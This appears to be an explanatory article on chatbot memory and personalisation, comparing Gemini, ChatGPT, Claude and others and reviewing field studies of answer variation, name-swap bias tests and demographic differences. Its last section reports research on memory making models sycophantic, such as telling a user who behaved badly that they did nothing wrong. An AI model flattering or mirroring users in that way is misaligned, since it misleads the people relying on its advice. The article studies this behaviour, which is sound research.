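Google began personalising Gemini's answers from past chats in August 2025. The feature was on by default, according to MobileSyrup, and started with one model in selected countries. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that Google started extending it to free users around the world in February 2026. Gemini can draw on an earlier conversation without the user mentioning it.

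Gemini does not use this material every time. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt to determine whether saved information or past chats could help. This could mean the model always receives a profile and uses it selectively, or the product adds the profile only to some requests. The profile might affect the tone of an answer to an unrelated question in the first case, but not in the second. Google does not disclose which is correct, although its privacy notice lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data that Gemini generates.

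The default reported at launch may not apply where EU or UK data protection law does, because Google names consent as its legal basis for the Memory feature there. In the same document, Google relies on "legitimate interests", a basis that doesn't require consent, for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. It is hard to tell from this what Gemini does for a European user who has never agreed to Memory.

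In November 2026, Google began rolling out the summary page where users can see and correct what Gemini remembers. The page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan. But *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the country, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the Gemini app. A tester who can't find the page in the phone app may find it in a browser.

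Gemini differs from Claude in two ways that affect how a researcher would set up an account. With Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats. Deleting a past chat also stops Gemini from using it, whereas in Claude the memory would remain after the chat was deleted.

### Search history, email and photos

Google holds far more data about many people than their conversations with Gemini. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets eligible users connect some of this data to the chatbot. Connecting apps is off by default, according to a Google statement quoted in Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. In March 2026, the feature was available only to adults in the United States who had a paid plan and used Gemini in English.

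Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists what users can connect to Gemini: Gmail, Calendar and Drive, data from Search and Maps, YouTube, Contacts, Wallet and, for some users, Photos. Gemini both looks things up in this data and draws inferences from it. For example, depending on the settings, it can link faces in someone's photos to locations and times to infer who their relatives are and where they have been.

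This choice is separate from the Memory setting. A person could turn off Memory and still get answers based on their search history, or connect no apps and still get answers based on old chats. An account with no Gemini chats is therefore a poor baseline if its owner has used Gmail for years and connected it. The tester needs a new Google account, or at least one with nothing connected.

Disconnecting an app doesn't remove details that Gemini has already mentioned in a chat, so users who want to remove them have to delete those chats too. If they delete an email or a photo instead, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

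Data can also move from Gemini to Search. *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced on 23 November 2026 that users could opt in to connecting the Gemini app, Wallet and Drive to AI Mode, Google Search's conversational feature. A chat with Gemini may then affect the answers the same person gets from Search.

In a help page from March 2026, Google describes a switch that turns off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat, which is convenient for testing. Gemini then answers without using past chats, connected apps or the user's own instructions, which is more than Claude's incognito mode excludes. Google may still save the chat and use it to personalise other chats. Users can also select "Try without personalization" under an answer to generate a new version. The account and prompt stay the same, but answers also vary at random, so a tester would have to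 repeat the comparison many times.

### Copilot, Meta AI and Grok

Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok also had some form of memory by spring 2025. The descriptions here date from that year, and Claude's memory has changed fundamentally since then, so anyone testing Copilot, Meta AI or Grok should first check that chatbot's current settings.

In April 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot would, with the user's permission, remember details such as favourite foods and relatives' birthdays. Users could opt out. In October, Microsoft added connectors, which let users link Copilot to Outlook, OneDrive, Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar.

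Meta AI can use data that people never typed into a chatbot. Meta announced in January 2025 that the assistant would draw on Facebook and Instagram data in the United States and Canada. In Meta's example, it suggests a family outing based partly on the home location in the user's Facebook profile and the country-music videos they have watched. When Meta launched a separate Meta AI app that April, the company listed profile details and the posts people like or engage with as sources. Even a person's first question can therefore get a personalised answer, and deleting every chat would not produce a fresh session.

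Since December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with its AI to choose posts and ads in most countries. A test could in principle affect its own results. If a researcher asks about gardening, sees more gardening posts and likes a few, those likes give Meta AI new data about the account.

xAI launched Grok's memory as a beta in April 2025, on its website and apps but not in the EU or the UK. Users could see what Grok remembered, delete items and turn the feature off.

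### The products side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means the company has not explained that detail of its current product. "Not stated" means the 2025 launch announcements did not cover the detail.

| Product | Loads into a new chat | Fetched on demand | Data from outside the chatbot | Default | Off switch | Temporary or incognito chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (autumn 2026) | Custom instructions and memory; exact text not disclosed | Details from past chats, on Plus and Pro | Gmail and, in the US, medical and bank records, if connected | Varies; free users in the EEA, UK and Switzerland had to opt in to chat-history memory in 2025 | Memory settings | User chooses whether it is personalised |
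| Claude (November 2026) | Styles and preferences; whether memory topics load is not disclosed | Past chats, on paid plans | Financial accounts, if linked (US, paid plans) | Memory on for individual plans; sensitive topics off | Pause, reset, or off for one chat | Removes memory; keeps styles and preferences |
| Gemini (autumn 2026) | Not disclosed | Past chats if judged helpful; method not disclosed | Gmail, Search, YouTube, Photos and others, if connected | Past chats on at launch in 2025; consent in the EU and UK; apps off | Memory and app settings, or off for one chat | Removes personalised answers and connected apps (as of 2025) |
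| Copilot (October 2025) | Not stated | Linked email and files | Microsoft and Google accounts, if linked | Memory with permission; nothing linked | Opt-out in settings | Not stated |
| Meta AI (April 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Facebook and Instagram profile and activity | Personalised in the US and Canada | Users can delete memories | Not stated |
| Grok (April 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Beta, not in the EU or UK | Off switch in settings | Not stated |

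The word "incognito" can mislead because it means different things in different products. Claude's incognito chat keeps the user logged in, but an incognito window in OpenAI's Atlas browser signs the user out of ChatGPT. OpenAI says chats in that window don't create memories or use custom instructions unless the user signs back in. Android Authority reports that Gemini's temporary chat disables connected apps and Gems (customised versions of Gemini), so it can change the available tools as well as the memory.

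## Eight hundred users put the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini

Providers' help pages list what a chatbot may load from an account, but not how much this changes its answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports a field study of this effect, in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same prompts to their own accounts and handed over the answers. These varied much more than answers from the same models through the API. It is hard to tell how much of the extra variation came from memory, because nobody repeated the prompts with personalisation off.

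### What the participants did

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues use the same data in *Personalization Double Binds* to compare answers by race and sex. They report that the data were collected in April and May 2025.

ChatGPT participants logged in, made sure memory was on and counted their saved memories. The survey then sent them to the custom instructions page and invited them to write some if they wanted to. Its links opened ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini selected so that everyone would use the same model. Gemini participants followed a very similar procedure with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

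Everyone then pasted 13 prompts into ChatGPT or Gemini, each in a new chat and in random order, and copied the answers back into the survey. The researchers limited the survey to 13 prompts because people in a pilot had abandoned longer versions. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations on one topic: films, cuisines, restaurants, haircuts, dating apps, companies, college majors, credit cards or Californian neighbourhoods. Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for knowledge and problem solving. The other two came from ETHICS, a benchmark for basic moral judgement.

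For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API at temperature 1, with no information about any user.

### Three kinds of invented user

The researchers also tried to imitate personalisation with sock puppets, or invented users. Each sock puppet was a piece of text they controlled and placed before the prompt in an API call.

One kind had a random history. The researchers drew 100 English conversations of more than four turns from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and put one before each prompt. Another kind had a relevant history. The researchers searched 478,000 WildChat conversations for the 100 closest to each prompt, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

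The remaining kind had a written profile, which combined a one-sentence description of a person, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village, with five sentences from another dataset, such as "I have eight grandchildren." The researchers paired the parts at random, so a profile could contradict itself.

The profiles were closest in form to ChatGPT's saved memories. A prompt that follows a whole old conversation is more like a question asked late in a long chat.

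### How to measure spread

For each recommendation question, the researchers took 100 answers from each group, or 500 recommended items. They used GPT-4o mini to turn the answers into lists and to merge different names for the same thing, such as "Get Out" and "Jordan Peele's 2017 Get Out", and checked the results by hand. They measured the spread of the items in three ways.

The number of unique items is a plain count of the different things recommended. Top-five coverage is the average share of answers that contain each of the five most popular items, so a lower figure means more variety. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

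H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is item *i*'s share of the 500 recommendations. Entropy is lowest when a few items take all the recommendations, and highest when no item occurs twice.

These invented cases show how the measures differ:

| 100 answers with five items each | Unique items | Top-five coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All name the same five | 5 | 100% | 1.61 |
| 99 name the same five, one names five others | 10 | 99% | 1.67 |
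| Half name one five, half name another five | 10 | 50% | 2.30 |
| No item occurs twice | 500 | 1% | 6.21 |

A single odd answer can double the number of unique items but hardly changes the other two measures. This matters in a field study, where a participant may paste the wrong text, or two spellings of a name may be counted as two items.

### Tesla and Patagonia

The answers participants received varied more than the API's on all nine recommendation questions, by all three measures and for both models. When asked "What are some companies I might like?", the API named Tesla in 93% of its answers and the outdoor clothing company Patagonia in 91%. Participants saw Tesla in 35% of their answers and Patagonia in 37%. Even if each percentage came from only 100 answers, the gap for Tesla would be more than ten times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

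Both kinds of history produced less variety than the real accounts, while the written profiles tended to produce more. Wang and colleagues see profiles as a promising way to simulate users, provided that the distribution of answers also matches. That is harder than matching the variety, because two groups could each name fifty companies with the same entropy and have none in common.

Users got nearly the same answer to some questions, even though they were logged in. *Personalization Double Binds* reports that ChatGPT offered both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 participants who got a usable answer about cuisines. Four got Ethiopian, three Chinese and one Vietnamese. Variety in company recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how much other answers vary.

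### Medical and moral questions

Both MMLU questions came from the "college medicine" category. One asks which of four DNA sequences could result from a point mutation and a deletion, and the other compares blood pressure in the neck and the knee. The ETHICS questions ask whether an excuse is acceptable. In one, a teacher skips the usual Friday spelling test because the pupils played soccer at recess.

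The researchers chose these four questions because the API's answers to them already varied, and they wanted to avoid questions that the models would always answer the same way. The results therefore don't measure how often an account changes the answer to a typical factual question.

On the medical questions, the answers participants received were more spread out than those from the API or any kind of sock puppet. On one question, participants received all four choices. Only the profile sock puppets came close to this, and they still received the correct choice more often than participants did. The appearance of a fourth choice is weak evidence by itself, since one copying error could produce it. Differences in spread are harder to judge on the ETHICS questions, which allow only two answers.

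### Benchmark scores for simulated users

Having real users run a whole benchmark would have cost too much, so the researchers used sock puppets, or simulated users, to see how much personalisation might change a score. They took 514 MMLU questions from HELM Lite, a public set of benchmarks with a leaderboard, and ran them for ten sock puppets with random histories and ten with profiles. They also ran the questions through the plain API ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

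Scores varied more between simulated users than between plain API runs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored lower than every plain run. The differences were modest in absolute terms, but so are the gaps between models on leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led HELM Lite's MMLU ranking with 80.9%, against 80.3% for DeepSeek v3, and only 3.7 points separated first place from fifth. Wang and colleagues found variation of about that size between simulated users and concluded that personalisation could completely reorder the ranking.

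A wide range of scores isn't enough to support this conclusion. If the same user histories lowered every model's score by three points, the order would stay the same. The ranking changes only if some models' scores fall more than others', and the researchers tested just two models, neither of which was among the leaders they named. A leaderboard could also average over many simulated users, and that average would vary much less than the gap between the best and worst of ten suggests. The result does show that a difference of 0.6 points between two models in plain API tests is a weak basis for predicting which will do better for a particular user.

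It is also unclear whether information about the user lowered the scores, because any long, irrelevant text before a question might distract a model. A researcher could check this by adding text of the same length that isn't about anyone, such as an encyclopedia article, and seeing whether the score falls as far.

The researchers also looked for answers that the plain API had not given. With GPT-4o mini, at least one random-history user got such an answer on 23% of the questions, compared with ten plain runs at temperature 1. With profiles, the share was 13%. For Gemini, the shares were 25% with random histories and 22% with profiles.

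Some of these new answers would have appeared anyway. If the plain model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, the probability that this answer is missing from ten runs but appears in the next ten is 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 24%. Most benchmark questions probably don't have a wrong answer that appears at about that rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 23%. A second batch of ten plain runs would have shown how much of it was due to chance.

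### What else differed from the API

The comparison between the API and the participants' accounts changed many things at once:

| Present in the accounts but not in the API calls | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|
| Saved memories | 238 of 400 ChatGPT participants had at least one |
| Custom instructions | 251 of 400 ChatGPT participants had supplied their name there |
| Search history | The researchers describe it as Gemini's source for personalisation at the time |
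| Location | Many restaurant recommendations were local |
| The product's system prompt and other interface effects | No separate measurement |
| Earlier messages in the same chat | Found in 4 of 32 usable ChatGPT links |

The researchers set aside answers to the restaurant question that named only chain restaurants. Participants recognised the restaurants as local in 90 of the remaining 153 ChatGPT answers (59%) and 269 of the 331 Gemini answers (81%). But a logged-out visitor might have received local recommendations too.

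Saved memories alone probably can't explain the Tesla result either. The article doesn't attribute the 93% and 35% to one chatbot, but suppose they describe ChatGPT. About 40% of its participants had no saved memories. If those people had received the same answers as the API, Tesla would have appeared in at least 38% of participants' answers, even if ChatGPT had never named it to anyone with memories. The observed figure was 35%. Sampling error could explain the three-point gap, but it seems very unlikely that having any saved memory would stop ChatGPT from naming Tesla. More likely, something else also changed the answers for people without memories. It may have been their custom instructions, which the survey had just invited them to write, or a difference between the ChatGPT product and the API.

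The dating-app answers point more clearly to the product. Through the API, GPT-4o mini never named an app aimed at queer users, whereas ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants. This doesn't look like personalisation, because only two of the 60 identified as queer men. Of the 77 queer participants, 14 (18%) were recommended any queer-targeted app, so at least 46 of the 60 Grindr recommendations went to other people. That is about one in seven of the other participants, which is not reliably different from 18%. ChatGPT named such apps more often than the API did, largely regardless of who was asking.

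The Gemini app differed from its API in the opposite direction. According to *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the companion paper, the API named queer-targeted apps 39% of the time, but only 8 of 72 queer participants (11%) got one in the app. If Gemini had used these participants' orientation to personalise its answers, the app's figure should have been higher than the API's. A simpler explanation would be that a system prompt or filter made the app more cautious, though the study can't confirm this.

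The Gemini example also means that the effect of memory could be larger than the gap between accounts and the API. Memory might make an answer more likely while the interface makes it less likely, and the two effects could partly cancel out. This is a real possibility, because Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found that interfaces differ from the API even with memory off.

### One answer per person

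Each participant asked each question only once. If 35% of participants see Tesla, the chatbot might always name Tesla to 35% of users and never to the rest, or every user might have the same 35% chance of seeing it. The survey data would look the same either way, even though the answer depends entirely on the account in the first case and not at all in the second.

In symbols, let *pᵢ* now be the probability that user *i* gets Tesla in an answer, and let *p* be the average over users. The total variance splits into two parts:

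*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*.

The total variance here is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. It combines random variation within each account with variation between accounts. With one answer per person, researchers can measure only the total. If participants had asked the question several times, the researchers could have estimated each part.

*Personalization Double Binds* has the same problem, because it measures personalisation as the average share of a user's recommendations that fall outside the five most popular items. By this measure, repeated API calls with no user would seem partly personalised whenever the model varied its list. The paper concludes that chatbots generally personalise more than people say they want, but some of the personalisation it counts must be ordinary randomness.

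Repeating the questions would still not have separated the effect of memory from other differences between accounts, such as location. The same participants would have had to ask the questions with memory on and off to do that. Adding both repeats and memory settings would have multiplied the number of prompts in a survey that people were already reluctant to finish.

### Wrong links and missing participants

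The researchers asked ChatGPT participants for share links (public addresses of their chats) for three of the 13 questions. They checked 50 randomly chosen links. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question, which left 32. Of these, 27 contained a proper answer, one had incorrect content, and four had earlier conversation above the question, although the researchers had told participants to start a new chat each time.

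Earlier conversation in a chat can change an answer even without memory. With only 32 usable links, the true share of chats with earlier conversation could plausibly be from about 4% to 29%. But even if it were 29% and none of those chats had mentioned Tesla, Tesla's share would have fallen from 93% to only 66%. These mistakes can't account for the main result, though they could matter for small differences. The check covered only ChatGPT.

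New chats were not completely independent either, because memory stayed on between prompts. For example, ChatGPT could have saved a note from the dating-app question and used it in a later answer. The random order would have kept this from affecting one question much more than another.

Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 806 (50.2%) dropped out. In follow-up feedback, people mentioned slow chatbots and reluctance to create an account or log in. Those who stayed may have been more comfortable with personalisation and may have had more information in their accounts. People on Prolific are likely to have more experience with technology than most people, and the sample leaned towards ages 25 to 44. The average effect among all users could therefore be larger or smaller than in this sample.

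The study still shows that, in spring 2025, repeated API calls were a poor substitute for asking real users what GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended to them. Someone who had tested only the API would have expected nearly every user to hear about Tesla. The study tested the account and product together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from memory.

### After spring 2025

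The journal *Patterns* published the study, with the same results, in December 2025 as an opinion article titled *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. By then, ChatGPT's chat-history memory had been extended to free users, and Gemini had begun to use past chats to personalise answers. The figures therefore come from older models that had much less access to users' past conversations than today's chatbots have.

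Later field studies have not filled the gap. In November and December 2025, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had volunteers ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search for recommendations. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports 600 volunteers and 12 prompts. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs and a less than 1-in-100 chance that ChatGPT or Google would give the same list of brands twice.

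Answers can differ this much without any personalisation. If a chatbot picked five brands at random from the same ten for everybody, there would be 252 possible selections, and two answers would match less than 0.4% of the time. Exact matches between lists are too strict a measure to show much about how accounts affect answers.

In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) watched 20 people build personal websites with ChatGPT accounts they had held for at least a year. ChatGPT could draw on their stored memories, and the participants mostly associated personalisation with a site's content rather than its design or code. Participants wrote their own prompts and did not repeat them with memory off, so the sessions can't show which features of a website came from memory and which came from the prompts.

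## Whether a user's name, race or sex changes the answers

To find out whether a chatbot treats men and women differently, researchers can send it the same prompt twice and change only the user's name. A consistent difference between the answers must come from the name. Researchers can also ask men and women to enter the prompt in their own accounts. This shows the answers people receive, though a difference could come from anything in those accounts. OpenAI swapped names and found that harmful stereotypes were rare. The field study of 800 users compared real accounts and found few differences between groups.

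### Swapping the name

Most research on algorithmic fairness has been about people being judged by an institution, such as job applicants whose CVs are screened by a program. A chatbot more often helps the applicant write the CV. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues therefore asked whether ChatGPT was fair to the person using it.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took real prompts and gave the model a name for the user through memory or custom instructions, as the product would. They then compared answers for names associated with men and women, and with four racial groups. The tests covered six OpenAI models and 66 tasks.

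The researchers had millions of answers to prompts from private chats. They used GPT-4o to read the answers in pairs, rate them for harmful stereotypes and describe how answers tended to differ between groups. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), one reason for using a model was that the team could study these patterns without reading the chats.

The ratings also had to allow for chance. Suppose a chatbot is asked for a costume idea and suggests a knight half the time and a princess the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of all pairs, Brian would get the knight and Ashley the princess, which looks like a stereotype even though the name had no effect. In another quarter, the suggestions would be reversed.

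The study cancelled out such accidents by rating each pair both ways. Write *s*(*a*, *b*) for how stereotyped it would be to give answer *a* to a man and answer *b* to a woman. If *a* is the answer the man's name received and *b* the answer the woman's name received, the net score is

average of [*s*(*a*, *b*) − *s*(*b*, *a*)].

If the name makes no difference, every pair is as likely in one order as in the other, and the average is zero.

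By this measure, harmful stereotypes occurred in less than 0.1% of cases overall. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, perhaps because the model chooses the characters and what they do. It was also higher when the name came from memory than from custom instructions. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time about sex but less often about race, so the results for race are less certain.

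The 0.1% leaves out differences that GPT-4o considered harmless, even if they appeared every time the name changed, so it is not the share of answers that a name changes. It is also an average over many kinds of request, including some, such as fixing code, where a name could hardly matter.

A name swap changes only the user's name, but real men and women may also ask about different things, write differently and have different notes in memory. If ChatGPT reacted to a user's interests or dialect, changing the name from Brian to Ashley would not reveal it.

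### Later tests of new models

OpenAI has continued to test for stereotypes with a smaller set of prompts. In the 2026 version, described in its safety report on GPT-5.5, the user gives a name in the chat, the model greets them, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o again rates the differences. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers to them.

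OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also ran the test on GPT-5.6.

The newer test is narrower than the original. It compares only male and female names, and it takes the name from the conversation instead of the account. It uses prompts that GPT-4o mini handled badly, but a newer model may have trouble with different prompts, and the factor of ten may not hold for that model.

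Findings also differ on how training affects bias. Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a helpful assistant, greatly reduced harmful stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning at this stage made answers more helpful but more biased. In this kind of training, a second model scores the answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. Demographic details in the prompt affected the scores, so the chatbot learned to react to those details too.

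Both findings can be true. OpenAI's training may have included other steps that reduced bias. Its study also counted only harmful stereotypes, whereas the 2026 paper looked for inconsistent answers wherever identity was irrelevant. The paper also found that forced-choice tests missed failures that appeared only when models wrote freely, so a chatbot could do well on such tests and still write different stories for Ashley and Brian.

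### Comparing real accounts

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang and colleagues compared the answers that men and women, and Black and White participants, received in the field study. They set aside the restaurant question and preregistered 22 comparisons for the other 12. For each chatbot, each group in a comparison had about 200 people.

For each group, they worked out what share of the recommendations went to each item. They measured the gap between two groups by the Jensen–Shannon distance. If item *i* has share *pᵢ* in one group and *qᵢ* in the other, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, the distance is

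*D* = √(½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)).

The distance between two groups is zero when each item has the same share in both, and reaches its maximum, about 0.83, when the groups have no items in common. Two random groups will almost never have a distance of exactly zero, so the researchers ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times.

With 22 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes the threshold stricter when few results stand out. At the 5% level, if only one result stood out, it would need a *p*-value below 0.05/22, or about 0.0023.

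Most comparisons showed no significant difference. The clearest exception was haircuts, where both chatbots gave men and women different answers. Gemini also gave them different recommendations for credit cards and for neighbourhoods in California.

The haircut result shows that the test could detect a strong difference between men and women, and that the chatbots had some clue to the sex of many participants. Yet ChatGPT's film recommendations did not differ detectably between men and women, so it seems to have used the clue for haircuts and made little use of it for films. Haircuts varied little between Black and White participants, so they provide no such check for race. The chatbots may have lacked information about participants' race, or they may have had it and not used it.

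Gemini's financial recommendations could matter more than its haircut recommendations. It tended to recommend credit cards with higher annual fees and neighbourhoods with higher median incomes to men, but the differences were small. The income figures are also crude, since an answer of "Los Angeles" is assigned a single income for the entire city.

US law prohibits advertisers from targeting housing or credit offers by sex or race, but Wang and colleagues consider it unclear how this applies to a chatbot's advice. It is also unclear whether Gemini responded to users' sex at all. Gemini drew on search history at the time, so if men and women had searched for different things, it could have given them different answers without inferring anyone's sex.

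### When the prompt states an identity

Many studies of bias put the user's identity into the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two such methods on the models from their field study. One began the prompt with a name strongly associated with a group, such as "My name is Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. The other, taken from *Stereotype or Personalization?* by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black."

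Both methods produced larger differences than the real accounts did. The added sentence had extreme effects on film recommendations:

| Film | Identity stated in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Little Women* | Woman | 100% | 100% |
| *Mad Max: Fury Road* | Man | 98% | 97% |
| *Black Panther* | Black | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to none of the invented men and *Mad Max* to none of the invented women. It recommended *Black Panther* to 6% of the invented White users. ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, 200 of whom were Black.

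Accounts often don't reveal a person's race, but this could fully explain the result only if almost none of them did. If the accounts of just one in ten Black participants using ChatGPT had revealed their race, and ChatGPT had reacted as GPT-4o mini did to the added sentence, about 20 people would have got *Black Panther*.

The wording of the prompt probably matters more. "Keep in mind that I am Black" is an instruction to use this fact, and a model that follows instructions will look for a film that seems relevant to it. A name or a note in memory comes with no such instruction and may be one of many facts about the user, so the model can treat it as background.

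Even a stored name may have little influence. Of the 251 ChatGPT participants who had put their name in their custom instructions, 97 asked "What is my name?" and were told that ChatGPT didn't know. Gemini answered with a name for only 67 of its 400 participants, and 19 of those names were wrong. The name may still have been in the context, but the models often failed to use it even when asked for it.

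Invented users also vary less than real ones. If a hundred prompts differ only in the words "a man" and "a woman", almost nothing else can affect the answer. Real men and women also differ in their hobbies, locations and settings, so the answers vary more within each group and a difference between the groups is harder to see.

Inferred race cannot fully explain the difference between the two *Black Panther* results. At the rate for the invented White users, about 24 of the 400 real users would have been recommended the film. Perhaps any mention of race makes the recommendation more likely, or perhaps the ChatGPT product recommends the film less often than the bare model does.

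Tests with stated identities are still useful because they show how a model can react to a strong cue, and some accounts may contain such cues. Kantharuban and colleagues found racially stereotyped recommendations even when users revealed their identity only indirectly.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) put invented user profiles into the memory of 15 models and tested how well the models understood emotions. The profiles significantly changed the results of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, and accuracy differed between demographic groups. Differences by age and sex remained when the models gave emotional advice. Researcher-written profiles are tidier than most real accounts, so users may see smaller effects. But real accounts may become more like the invented ones as chatbots build fuller profiles of their users.

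### What the field study could have missed

Two hundred people per group are enough to detect large differences, such as those for *Little Women*, but not small ones. If a chatbot recommends a film to 10% of men, it would have to recommend it to about 20% of women for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the stricter threshold of 0.0023, it would have to recommend it to about 24% of women.

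If harmful stereotypes occurred in one answer in a thousand, the rate OpenAI reported, a group of 200 answers would contain none about 82% of the time. The field study therefore can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's figure.

The comparison also covered only the items in each list. If a chatbot recommended the same credit card to a man and a woman but explained the fees more simply to one of them, the distance between their lists would still be zero. Each person asked only once, so the lists were also noisy.

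Among ChatGPT participants, 49 of the 200 Black users were under 25, compared with 9 of the 200 White users. This age gap could have created an apparent racial difference or hidden a real one. Men and women were much more evenly matched, with 28 men and 30 women under 25.

The accounts also held less information about their users than they would today. Of the 400 ChatGPT participants, 319 were on the free plan, which did not yet have chat-history memory. With newer models and fuller memories, answers could differ more between groups.

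### When answers are too generic

Treating everyone alike can also serve some people badly. In the field study, ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to nearly everybody and hardly ever suggested Ethiopian. If the standard answer suits the majority best, other users get worse recommendations even though the chatbot's answers don't depend on who they are.

Wang and colleagues surveyed another 1,200 Americans, 300 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 of 60 questions for a chatbot and marked the ones they wanted a personalised answer to. For what to make for dinner, 66% wanted one, compared with about 21% for writing a piece of Python code. Participants also chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should take into account.

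| | Black participants | White participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for which they wanted their race considered | 16.7% | 11.1% | – | – |
| Questions for which they wanted their sex considered | – | – | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Worry about generic answers (0–10) | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotypes (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe a personalisation double bind for Black users and women, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. If these users let a chatbot consider their identity, they risk stereotypes, which the paper treats as direct discrimination. If they don't, they risk answers designed for someone else, which it treats as indirect discrimination. Black participants and women were more worried about both risks.

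The survey's wording may have increased the worry about generic answers. Before that question, participants were told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated and "Asian or White", and that a default answer might be aimed at such users. This introduction mentioned race but not sex, and the gap in worry was much larger by race (1.4 points) than by sex (0.4). The worry about stereotypes is harder to explain this way, since that question had no such introduction.

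Participants' preferences also don't support tailoring every answer to a user's race. Even Black participants did not want their race considered for about five in six questions. Demand was higher on some topics. The paper reports that 25% wanted haircut advice to reflect their race and 37% wanted film recommendations to reflect their sex, but the field study found little variation of the kind they wanted on those topics.

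A user who wants Ethiopian recipes can ask for them, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess the user's ancestry. But this works only for people who already know what the standard answer leaves out. General instructions are harder to write. When the researchers asked participants to tell a chatbot when to personalise, 22% ruled out personalisation for work and 9% wanted it only for work, while many others wrote instructions too vague to follow.

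Wang and colleagues suggest making the standard answers less centred on the majority. A dinner list that regularly included Ethiopian and Vietnamese dishes would be more useful to some people whom the current list overlooks, without the chatbot needing to know who they were. Answers would also vary more for everyone, so a tester who saw an unusual cuisine could not assume that account information had caused it.

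## Whether memory makes chatbots agree more with their users

An account can reveal what a user believes and how they like to see themselves, as well as their name or sex. A chatbot that uses this information may give more helpful answers, or it may just take the user's side more often. In experiments, memory made several models agree with users much more. The size of the effect varied widely between models and depended on how the researchers wrote the memory and told the model to use it. None of these experiments measured agreement in a consumer account.

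### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring the user too much. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Agreement sycophancy means protecting the user's good opinion of themselves, for example by telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy means adopting the user's viewpoint, which a model can do without saying it agrees, for example by describing a news story in liberal terms to a liberal.

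To study both kinds with real user data, the researchers had 38 students from 11 US colleges use the study's chatbot for two weeks instead of their usual ones. It ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. On average, each participant sent 90 queries and had a conversation of 34,416 tokens.

### "Was I wrong?"

To test for agreement sycophancy, the researchers used ten posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. In one post, a traveller stuck in France for 17 hours went to a free hotel, leaving behind a friend who had no visa and could not leave the airport. The researchers used ChatGPT to shorten the posts, remove the poster's age and gender, and end each one with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

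Five models then gave advice under four conditions:

- with no context
- after unrelated conversations, as long in total as the participant's own
- after the participant's own chats
- with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences, which a language model had distilled from those chats

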